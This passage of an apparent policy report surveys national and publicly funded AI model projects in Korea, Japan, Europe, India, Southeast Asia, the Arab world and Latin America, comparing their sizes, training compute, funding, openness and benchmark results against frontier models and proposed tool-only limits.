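The plan depends on parliament approving the budget in December, after which the ministry will choose a lead developer by tender, perhaps in February, according to IT之家's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Stan's *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung has publicly backed the plan, in addition to 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in 2027. The old contest will continue, and its two winners, due in February, may join the frontier project.

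Some Korean experts doubt that the two programmes make sense together. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who said that the original contest had also set out to build a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to abandon the contest's models if the frontier project succeeds.

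It is also unclear whether the project would publish its weights, as the ministry seems not to have said. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026) reports that the ministry's second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, described the future model as a strategic asset for national security at a press briefing in October. The state also wants a financial return on its shares. Both are reasons to keep a model closed, though Korea's recent large models have been open.

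### Japan, Canada, Germany and Israel

Japan's economy ministry has subsidised computing for model developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, used this support to train a model with 172 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens, and published it with its data in December 2024. A month earlier, SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary, had released a model with more than 400 billion weights. It saved compute by copying parts of its 70-billion-weight model eight times and training the copies further so that they specialised.

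Several other Japanese developers adapt foreign models. ELYZA, which belongs to the telecoms group KDDI, has built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. If the United States and China stopped their developers from publishing stronger models, ELYZA could keep the weights it already has but would get no better ones to build on.

In December 2025 the Japanese press reported that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen (then about $6.4 billion) over five years on a domestic model with a trillion weights. A new company with SoftBank and the Tokyo start-up Preferred Networks among its members would build it. The plan involves more public money than Korea's frontier project, though over a longer period.

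Cohere, in Toronto, is the most commercially established developer in the four countries. Former Google researchers founded it in 2019, and in August 2025 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Its customers are mainly companies and governments that want to run AI on their own machines, so it designed Command A, a model with 111 billion weights released in March 2025, to run on only two data-centre chips. Cohere publishes weights for non-commercial use and sells business licences. In December 2024, Canada's federal government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing.

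In Germany, Aleph Alpha once hoped to become Europe's OpenAI. In 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, although a large part was research grants and promised business. By September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had said that a European language model was not enough to make a business, and the company had turned to software that helps customers use other developers' models. Pharia-1, the open model it released that summer, has only 7 billion weights.

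Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes image generators. Several of its founders helped create Stable Diffusion, the open image model that became popular in 2022. In December 2025 the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion. Aguirre's scheme would count its models as expert but narrow, so tool-only rules should allow them. The company is relevant here only because its staff know how to train large models and could in principle train a different kind.

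Israel's AI21 Labs published Jamba 1.5 Large in August 2024. The model has 398 billion weights and uses 94 billion of them for each token, four times as many as K2 Horizon's flagship. The company later moved towards small models, including one with 3 billion weights in October 2025. That December the Israeli press reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy AI21 for as much as $3 billion, largely for its staff. A sale would give those researchers an American employer and probably put them within reach of American rules.

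The table lists the largest open model each developer trained itself. For all except IFM and the three Korean finalists, it covers releases up to the end of 2025.

| Country | Developer and model | Date | Total weights | Active weights | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | TII, Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 180 billion | Abu Dhabi government |
| UAE | IFM, K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | Abu Dhabi government, through MBZUAI |
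| South Korea | LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | July 2026 | 750 billion | 37 billion | LG, with state-funded chips |
| South Korea | SK Telecom, A.X K2 | July 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | SK Telecom, with state-funded chips |
| South Korea | Upstage, Solar Open 2 | By August 2026 | 250 billion | 15 billion | Private investors, with state-funded chips |
| South Korea | Naver, HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | December 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | Naver |
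| Japan | SB Intuitions, Sarashina2-8x70B | November 2024 | Over 400 billion | Not given | SoftBank |
| Japan | National Institute of Informatics, LLM-jp-3 | December 2024 | 172 billion | 172 billion | Japanese government |
| Canada | Cohere, Command A | March 2025 | 111 billion | 111 billion | Private investors |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha, Pharia-1 | August 2024 | 7 billion | 7 billion | German companies |
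| Germany | Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 (images) | November 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | Private investors |
| Israel | AI21, Jamba 1.5 Large | August 2024 | 398 billion | 94 billion | Private investors, including Google and Nvidia |

### Who could train at the frontier by the end of 2028

Probably none of these developers will reach the frontier, if that means matching the best American models of the time. Korea has published the most detailed plan, but its vice minister said at the October briefing that competing on equal terms with American companies was unrealistic, as 안 reported. Ryu's stated aim is to come close to China's best open models. The compute figures support the vice minister's assessment. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025, several times what Korea's planned cluster, which doesn't exist yet, could do in 90 days of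 16-bit training.

Korea could plausibly reach the lower target. It has several teams that have trained models with more than 200 billion weights, a government willing to pay, and a start-up already in the world's top ten on one index. Its plan could still fail because of delays or the disputes over fairness that have surrounded the contest from the start.

The case for Abu Dhabi rests on IFM's 30-point jump and on a government rich enough to pay for a much larger run. The evidence is weaker than for Korea, because IFM has published no budget or chip order for its next model, and its access to chips depends on American export licences. Japan is a less likely candidate. The reported funding would be enough for a serious attempt, but by the end of 2025 no Japanese developer had published a model close to the best open ones.

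Nothing in the records of Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs or AI21 suggests a frontier-scale training run for a general-purpose model. Cohere could probably raise the money for one, but its business depends on models that customers can run cheaply.

Motif is harder to classify. The ministry described it as a company with a small research staff, and it joined the contest late, but its model scored 16 points higher than LG's and matched the score K2 Horizon's flagship got a few weeks later. A list of likely developers based on budgets and weight counts at the start of 2026 would have left Motif out.

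## Publicly funded, fully open models in Europe

Like IFM in Abu Dhabi, most publicly funded projects in Europe aim to publish their training data and code as well as their weights. Their models are weaker than Mistral's, but the EU is offering much more computing time for a bigger model.

### What data and code add to the weights

A ministry or a hospital may have to show where a model's training text came from and whether the developer had a right to use it. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) says published data makes a real difference for companies with such duties. Public funders also want an alternative to foreign suppliers. The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B* lists "limited openness and uncertain availability" among the risks of relying on companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba.

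An outsider who has only a model's weights can run, test and fine-tune it. Access to the training data also lets them check whether it included a particular newspaper or the answers to a benchmark. Intermediate checkpoints help show when a model's behaviour changed during training. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) describes a hypothetical laboratory that finds a model's Norwegian grammar improving while it gets more names wrong. The laboratory can test earlier checkpoints to see when the problem began, then look in the training logs for what changed around that time, though it would still need experiments to prove the cause.

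To reproduce a full training run, an outsider collects the source datasets, applies the published filters, trains a model on the text in the original stages with the original settings, and compares the results with the published logs and checkpoints. The new model would be close to the original but not identical, because rounding differs slightly between sets of chips. A single missing dataset prevents a full reproduction. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-backed consortium, released its Prelude 9B model in early December 2026 without the data for its final training phase, about 2 trillion of its 10 trillion training tokens, so for now outsiders cannot repeat that phase.

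An outsider can also resume training from a checkpoint saved partway through the original run. The Swiss developers of Apertus kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) constant for most of the run and lowered it only over the last 1.5 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Someone who wanted a version with more computer code, or without the filter for toxic text, could take a checkpoint from just before the rate began to fall and redo only the last tenth of the training.

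### From BLOOM to Prelude

The first large project of this kind was BLOOM, which more than a thousand volunteer researchers, coordinated by Hugging Face, built and released in July 2022. The French state gave them about €3 million worth of computing time on 384 Nvidia A100 chips in its Jean Zay supercomputer. BLOOM had 176 billion weights but only about two training tokens for each, a tenth of the ratio DeepMind recommended that year, and it performed poorly for its size. Its licence banned a list of harmful uses, so it was not strictly open source.

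| Model | Funder | Computer | Weights | Training tokens | Languages | Approximate training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | French state | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 46 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Salamandra 7B, October 2024 | Spanish government and EU | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 7.8 billion | 12.9 trillion | 35 | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Swiss public institutions | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 1,811 | 6.7 × 10^24 |
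| EuroLLM-22B, by February 2026 | EU | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 35 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| Prelude 9B, December 2026 | EU and partners | Leonardo, Italy | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 35 | 5.5 × 10^23 |

Apart from Apertus, these models each took between 4 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Prelude used only about 40% more compute than BLOOM had four years earlier. The newer models are much better for their size because their developers trained them on far more text, and better text.

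EuroLLM comes from universities and companies in Portugal, France, Britain and elsewhere. Its technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), describes results competitive with those of similarly sized models, and the team published its web data and training code. But the team relied partly on foreign models. It used Alibaba's Qwen to write and grade mathematics problems for the last training phase, and took other answers from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Counting those models' training compute, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes, could put EuroLLM's total well above the figure in the table.

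OpenEuroLLM has 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. It trained its Prelude 9B model on 1,024 chips, using text that was about 80% English, mathematics or code. In the consortium's own tests, Prelude ranked among the strongest of the open models compared on multilingual tasks. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* also warns that the model has no safety filtering and "no refusal behaviour". An outsider therefore has no refusals to remove, but the model is unlikely to be dangerous because it is small and cannot yet follow instructions. The consortium has promised a version that follows instructions and has begun training a model with 32 billion weights.

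National projects mostly serve particular languages. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center built Salamandra for Spain's languages and other European ones, and followed it in 2025 with the 40-billion-weight ALIA-40b. Portugal launched Amália in July 2026, according to *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026). The Latvian company Tilde trained the 30-billion-weight TildeOpen with computing time it won in an EU competition. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that the model makes up to ten times fewer language errors than leading models, and they attribute this to careful selection and balancing of data.

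The Dutch project GPT-NL shows that full openness can conflict with paying for data. GPT-NL, which received €13.5 million from the Dutch government in 2023, set out to use only text it had a clear right to use. In 2025, Dutch news publishers agreed to supply their articles in return for a share of licence income. GPT-NL presumably can't give those articles away, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the full training run.

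### How the Swiss built Apertus

Apertus is the largest of these projects by compute and the best documented. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technology institute in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it on 2 September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the whole process, including what went wrong.

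Most of the text came from public collections of web pages gathered between 2013 and 2024. Many site owners have since told AI companies to stay away, usually through robots.txt, a small file that lists which automated visitors may read a site. Developers who respect these files generally apply the version in force when they collected a page. The Swiss team applied the January 2025 version to all the older pages as well:

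1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages.
2. It downloaded each site's robots.txt file, where the site was still online, and looked for rules against known AI crawlers.
3. If a site blocked them, the team removed the site's blocked pages from every year of the collection.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. The team kept the text of sites with no robots.txt file, and didn't check sites below the top million. The method didn't protect authors whose work had been copied to another site. It therefore respects many objections but doesn't establish consent. The team also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and dropped the most toxic 5% of documents in nine languages.

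To stop the model from reproducing its training text verbatim, the developers left about one token in fifty out of the training signal. They left out the same tokens whenever a passage recurred, so the model never learned the passage in full. To test this, they planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training text, some up to 128 times, and found that the model did not reproduce them. They published the extracts so others can repeat the test.

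The main run used about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer in Lugano, with up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips at a time. At commercial rental rates of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $12 million to $18 million. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with the early problems solved, repeating the run would take 90 days on 4,096 chips and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. They also report that switching to 8-bit arithmetic made training about 26% faster, but that the model's errors jumped after some 300 billion tokens and the team had to go back.

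### How Apertus compares with commercial models

The percentages in the table come from the team's own tests. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Global-MMLU is its multilingual version. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text.

| Model | Released | MMLU | Global-MMLU | HellaSwag, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 69.6 | 62.7 | 55.3 |
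| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | December 2024 | 87.5 | 77.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 86.6 | 77.7 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 83.6 | 75.3 | 49.8 |
| EuroLLM-22B preview | 2025 | 65.3 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| Salamandra 7B | October 2024 | 52.4 | 43.1 | 45.9 |

Apertus led on everyday reasoning in many languages but trailed older commercial models by 14 to 18 points on MMLU. The team did not test closed models. In March 2023, OpenAI reported MMLU scores of about 70% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 86% for GPT-4. The test settings differed, but Apertus's MMLU score was close to that of GPT-3.5, which came out almost three years earlier.

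Compute doesn't explain the gap with Llama, because the Swiss had enough chips for the main run and Meta also trained a 70-billion-weight model on about 15 trillion tokens. Some of the gap came from later training, since most rivals had used reinforcement learning to improve at mathematics and code and the Swiss had not. But before that stage, Apertus was already 11 points behind Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU and only 4 points ahead of its own 8-billion-weight version. The developers suspect that they set the large model's learning rate too low, and say that a tight schedule left no time to test other values at scale. They also had much less experience than Meta. The opt-outs may have removed some unusually good text, but they covered only 8% of the English tokens, which seems too little to explain most of the difference.

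The latest version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). It continues the training of the first version and adds image input, audio input and tool use, according to Hack Apertus, a series of developer events. These additions bring it closer to being usable as an agent. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reported four million downloads but weaknesses on key tasks. The project's community lead told Swissinfo that there were at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative models. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

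### The Commission's 400-billion-weight competition

In February 2026, the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model with more than 400 billion weights. On 19 June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The model is to cover all 24 official EU languages. The rules required open weights, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. An earlier EU competition, for models of at least 30 billion weights, let winners publish their research findings instead of a model (CORDIS, *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*).

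The prize is computing time from EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* puts it at up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for one year. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Leonardo, LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 together add the equivalent of perhaps 13,000 H100s. Of that combined total, 2.5% is about 900 chips, which at 35% of top speed would complete about 10^25 FLOP in a year. The true figure could be half that, because host countries keep part of the time on these machines, or it could be higher, because EuroHPC also has newer machines.

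That is about three times the estimate for K2 Horizon's flagship, which has 375 billion weights. EUROPA can therefore probably train a model of the required size, especially if the model uses only some of its weights for each token. But size alone won't put the model at the frontier, as LG's 750-billion-weight model showed. Domyn has already built a 355-billion-weight model, so it has relevant experience. If the year of computing began soon after the award, training would finish around the middle of 2027.

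Public computing time seems hard to get even for a favoured project such as OpenEuroLLM. The project has time on four EuroHPC machines, but its coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, said in OpenEuroLLM (2026) that securing more compute for the final models remained a significant challenge.

### Gigafactories and the prospect of a frontier run

The EU's larger plan is to pay for computing time in up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres that private consortia would build and run. ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and at least €20 billion in expected private investment. Most of the public funding would come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

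The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, and the call for tenders opened on 30 July 2026 with an original deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets later deadlines, 3 December for one part and 4 February 2027 for the other, because some governments needed longer to commit money. Winners should begin operating within 18 months of selection, so they are unlikely to start before the second half of 2028.

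Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI supercomputers have now. Compared with JUPITER, that means at least 72,000 chips. If they were as fast as Nvidia's B200, a training run using the whole gigafactory could complete about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, roughly what xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. That would probably be well short of the frontier by late 2028, and the operator would have to turn away its other customers during the run.

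Europe's public machines therefore can't support a frontier run now, and the gigafactories probably won't change that before 2029. The existing machines could still support a run large enough to break some tool-only rules. JUPITER alone has about two and a half times the computing power of the cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4. CSCS gave Apertus up to 38% of the chips in Alps, and the same share of JUPITER would complete about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is nearly four times what Apertus took and 25 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

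The main obstacle is that thousands of scientists share these machines, and public bodies would have to decide to put one model ahead of their work. A government that joined a tool-only regime could therefore stop such a run by refusing the machine time. If no government joined, a project like EUROPA would be more likely than Mistral to publish a forbidden model, because its funding terms commit it to open weights before anyone has tested what the model can do.

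## National-language models in India, Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Latin America

Commercial models work best in English and a few other widely written languages, so governments and companies elsewhere have paid for models built for their own languages. Most of these models are small, and many started from weights that Meta, Google or Alibaba published. The main exception is Sarvam AI in Bengaluru, which trains its models from scratch and plans one about as large as Mistral's Large 4.

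### Scarce text, costly tokens and home-made tests

A good general model needs trillions of tokens of training text, and most languages have far less than that online. Arabic has some 400 million speakers, but in 2023 the developers of Jais, an Arabic model from Abu Dhabi, could gather only about 55 billion tokens of Arabic text. They machine-translated English text to bring the total to 72 billion, repeated some of it, and still trained on more than twice as much English and code as Arabic.

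The second problem is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens for the model to process. Developers usually build one by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common English words end up as single tokens, while words from languages that are rare in the sample stay in fragments. The Hindi greeting "namaste" has six characters in the Devanagari script, each stored as three bytes, so a tokenizer built from a sample with no Devanagari text would need 18 tokens for it. Researchers at Oxford found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

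The 2023 paper *Typhoon: Thai Large Language Models*, from the technology arm of the Thai banking group SCBX, reports that adding Thai tokens to Mistral 7B's tokenizer made it 2.62 times as efficient on Thai text as OpenAI's tokenizer of the time. A Thai document that takes 10,000 tokens with the Typhoon tokenizer would take 26,200 with OpenAI's. At the same price per token, a customer would pay 2.62 times as much to process the document with OpenAI's tokenizer. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once could fit twelve such documents using Typhoon's tokenizer but only four using OpenAI's. A developer training on a fixed number of tokens would also get through only 38% as much Thai text with OpenAI's tokenizer.

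A better tokenizer saves money but adds little ability. Chariot, one of the first four teams in the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that Chariot needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than OpenAI's tokenizer does, but that performance on Indian languages improves by only 5% to 8% for the same compute.

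Weak benchmarks make progress hard to judge. TII's *Alyah* explains that most Arabic tests cover the formal written language, while people talk, joke and tell stories in dialects. Developers therefore write their own tests, and their own models tend to win. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write reference answers and used Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. Its 105-billion-weight model won 90% of the comparisons, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. That is decent evidence that the model writes good Tamil or Odia, but little evidence of whether it could carry out a long task alone.

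### Starting from scratch or from foreign weights

A developer who trains from scratch starts with random weights and chooses the tokenizer, the data and the design. Sarvam's 105-billion-weight model uses 10.3 billion weights per token and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed, that would take roughly 520,000 chip-hours and cost $1 million to $1.6 million at the rental prices used earlier for Apertus. Salaries, data, experiments and later training would add a lot to that cost.

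The cheaper way is continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a finished open model further on local text. LatamGPT, a project of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and more than sixty other institutions, started from the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026) puts the additional text at 300 billion tokens, which implies about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and perhaps $180,000 to $270,000 of rented computing. That is consistent with the initial funding of about $550,000 reported in Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*. Meta used about fifty times as much compute to train the original model. The Brazilian start-up Maritaca AI reported a similar saving in 2023, when it adapted foreign models to Portuguese for 3% or less of their original training budgets.

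The saving comes with a loss of ability, because training on new text can overwrite what the model already knew. CENIA's partners released LatamGPT's weights in June 2026 without benchmark results, so Araujo, in *Local Knowledge at a Price*, ran the tests independently:

| Test | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 |
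| Academic questions in Spanish (MMLU-ProX) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 |
| School mathematics in Spanish (MGSM) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

LatamGPT gained two points on local knowledge and lost almost sixteen on academic questions. Araujo attributes the loss to the continued training, but some of it may come from the fine-tuning afterwards, in which Meta has much more experience. A newer Google model less than half the size easily beats LatamGPT at everything except local knowledge. Araujo explains that with an adapted model "you inherit its ceiling".

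AI Singapore, the government-backed programme behind the SEA-LION models, avoids part of this problem by changing its base model often. It trained its first models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, from scratch. It has since built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. It chooses a base partly for its tokenizer. William Tjhi, AI Singapore's head of artificial intelligence, said in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that Gemma's tokenizer worked better on the region's languages.

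AI Singapore switches base models often, which protects it from losing any one supplier but not from losing all of them. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the Qwen base model was trained on 36 trillion tokens and that the partners added 100 billion from Southeast Asia, an increase of 0.3%. The newest version, from May 2026, also needed a second Qwen model as a teacher. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team used logit distillation, which trains the smaller model to match the probabilities the larger one gives to each possible next token. Commercial services rarely reveal all those probabilities, so in practice the method requires the teacher's weights.

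If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, these projects would be in the same position as ELYZA in Japan. Their models would fall further behind each year unless they switched to a base model from Paris, Abu Dhabi, Seoul or Switzerland.

### The main projects

The table lists each project's newest main model. For Sahabat-AI, Typhoon, Jais, ALLaM, Fanar and Sabiá, it covers open releases up to the end of 2025.

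| Country | Model | Date | Weights | Built on | Main funder | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sarvam-105B-1711 | November 2026 | 105 billion (10.3 billion active) | From scratch | Private investors, with subsidised chips | Apache 2.0 |
| India | BharatGen Param2 | February 2026 | 17 billion (2.4 billion active) | From scratch | Indian government | Non-commercial |
| Singapore | SEA-LION v4.5 | May 2026 | 27 billion | Qwen 3.6 | Singapore government | MIT |
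| Indonesia | Sahabat-AI | June 2025 | 70 billion | Llama 3.1, through SEA-LION | GoTo and Indosat | Meta's Llama licence |
| Thailand | Typhoon 2.5 | Late 2025 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | Qwen 3 | SCBX | Apache 2.0 |
| UAE | Jais 2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | From scratch | G42 and MBZUAI | Apache 2.0 |
| UAE | Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 billion | Falcon-H1 Arabic | Abu Dhabi government | Not stated at launch |
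| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 7B | Early 2025 | 7 billion | From scratch | Saudi government | Apache 2.0 |
| Qatar | Fanar-1-9B | 2025 | 9 billion | Gemma 2 | Qatari government | Apache 2.0 |
| Chile and partners | LatamGPT | June 2026 | 70 billion | Llama 3.1 | CENIA and a regional development bank | Meta's Llama licence |
| Brazil | Sabiá-7B | 2023 | 7 billion | Llama | Maritaca AI | Research only |

### India

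Sarvam built its 2025 model, Sarvam-M, on the weights of a foreign model, Mistral Small. In February 2026 it completed two models trained from scratch in India, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights, and published both under Apache 2.0. The company has since raised $234 million in a round led by the Indian technology firm HCLTech (Open Source For You, *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*, 2026).

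The two models did much better in Sarvam's tests than in outside ones. Sarvam described the larger as matching or beating most frontier models of its class. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave it 18 on the Intelligence Index, against 33 for OpenAI's similarly sized gpt-oss-120b. In April, Sarvam's best model could handle a customer's call, and it was relatively good at some tasks that involve using tools, where it beat the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. But it was almost useless at running a computer by itself, scoring 1.5% on a hard test of coding and command-line work, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air.

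On 22 November Sarvam published an improved version of its 105B model. *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it averaged 73.9 in internal tests on eight benchmarks for conversational agents, about level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheap, light models, so Sarvam's model is well short of the frontier. A compressed copy fits on one 96-gigabyte GPU.

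Sarvam's next model, announced in July, matters more. *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company plans to build it from scratch with more than a trillion weights. *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (金融界, 2026) gives a target of six months, or the end of January 2027, and lists coding, cybersecurity and scientific research as the intended uses. If the model had as many active weights as Large 4 and used as many training tokens as Sarvam's current model, training it would take about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

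Sarvam can probably get enough chips for that. In 2025 the Indian government allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months, and that many could finish such a run in under four weeks. So far the government has provided a discount rather than a grant. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said that about 20 start-ups got chips at 40% off and that the subsidy went to the cloud providers. The government could still withdraw the discount, but Sarvam also has chips that it obtained privately.

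Sarvam has published at least one model that a tool-only regime should allow. Its decision model, described in webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time, open weights* (2026), returns quick decisions for business software, and companies can run it on their own machines.

BharatGen, which began at IIT Bombay in 2024, has more public money but smaller ambitions. Kanchwala's *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* (2026) puts its allocation from the IndiaAI Mission at 988.6 crore rupees, roughly $100 million. Its main language model, Param2, covers 22 Indian languages and English. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026) lists about 22 trillion training tokens, almost twice as many as Sarvam's larger model had, but only 2.4 billion active weights. Training therefore took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

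Param2 can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, so an agent built on it would soon run out of room for its notes. BharatGen chose to keep its models small. Its chief executive, Rishi Bal, told Business Today that most organisations need expertise in their own field, adapted to local conditions (*Most real-world use cases don't need trillion-parameter AI*, 2026).

### Southeast Asia

SEA-LION is one of two models in a S$70 million national programme in Singapore. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that SEA-LION was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". In November 2025, the version built on Qwen ranked first among open models under 200 billion weights on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages that AI Singapore runs.

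AI Singapore says the new version "has not been aligned for safety" and tells users to do the safety alignment themselves. The model may keep some of Qwen's refusals after the extra training, but AI Singapore did not test how well it resists attempts to get around them.

Two companies, the ride-hailing group GoTo and the telecoms operator Indosat, lead Indonesia's Sahabat-AI. They built their 70-billion-parameter model on a SEA-LION model that AI Singapore had built on Llama 3.1. If Meta stopped publishing its models, the Indonesian developers would therefore be affected through their reliance on AI Singapore. Typhoon's developers in Thailand, more like AI Singapore, have switched base models, moving from Mistral to Llama, Gemma and Qwen in about two years.

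### The Arab world

Abu Dhabi's Arabic models depend least on foreign weights. G42's subsidiary Inception, MBZUAI and the American chipmaker Cerebras built the first Jais from scratch in 2023. They based a larger one on Meta's Llama 2 in 2024, then trained Jais 2 from scratch.

TII starts from its own Falcon models. TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* reports that the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 Arabic scored 75.36% on a public leaderboard for Arabic, ahead of Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 models twice its size. The website AI in Arabia reports a score of 71.47% for the 7-billion-parameter version and places it above ALLaM 7B and Fanar-1-9B.

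TII then adapted Falcon-H1 Arabic to the Emirati dialect and announced the new model, Falcon-Emirati, as part of its Falcon Chat service. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on TII's Alyah test, the best of the open models compared, according to البيان's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have each trained some models from scratch and built others on American ones. The Saudi data and AI authority trained ALLaM 7B from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on 1.2 trillion of mixed Arabic and English. It built the larger early versions of ALLaM on Llama 2. The state-owned company Humain later took over ALLaM and put a 34-billion-weight version into its chat service, but had not published that version's weights by the end of 2025. In Qatar, a public research institute trained one 7-billion-weight Fanar model from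 scratch and built the stronger one on Google's Gemma 2.

### Brazil

Maritaca AI, which makes Brazil's best-known language models, published Sabiá-7B but sells its later and better models only as an online service. Tucano, a small academic project, trained Portuguese models from scratch and published them with their training data in 2024. The largest has 2.4 billion weights.

### Which of these models could cross a tool-only line

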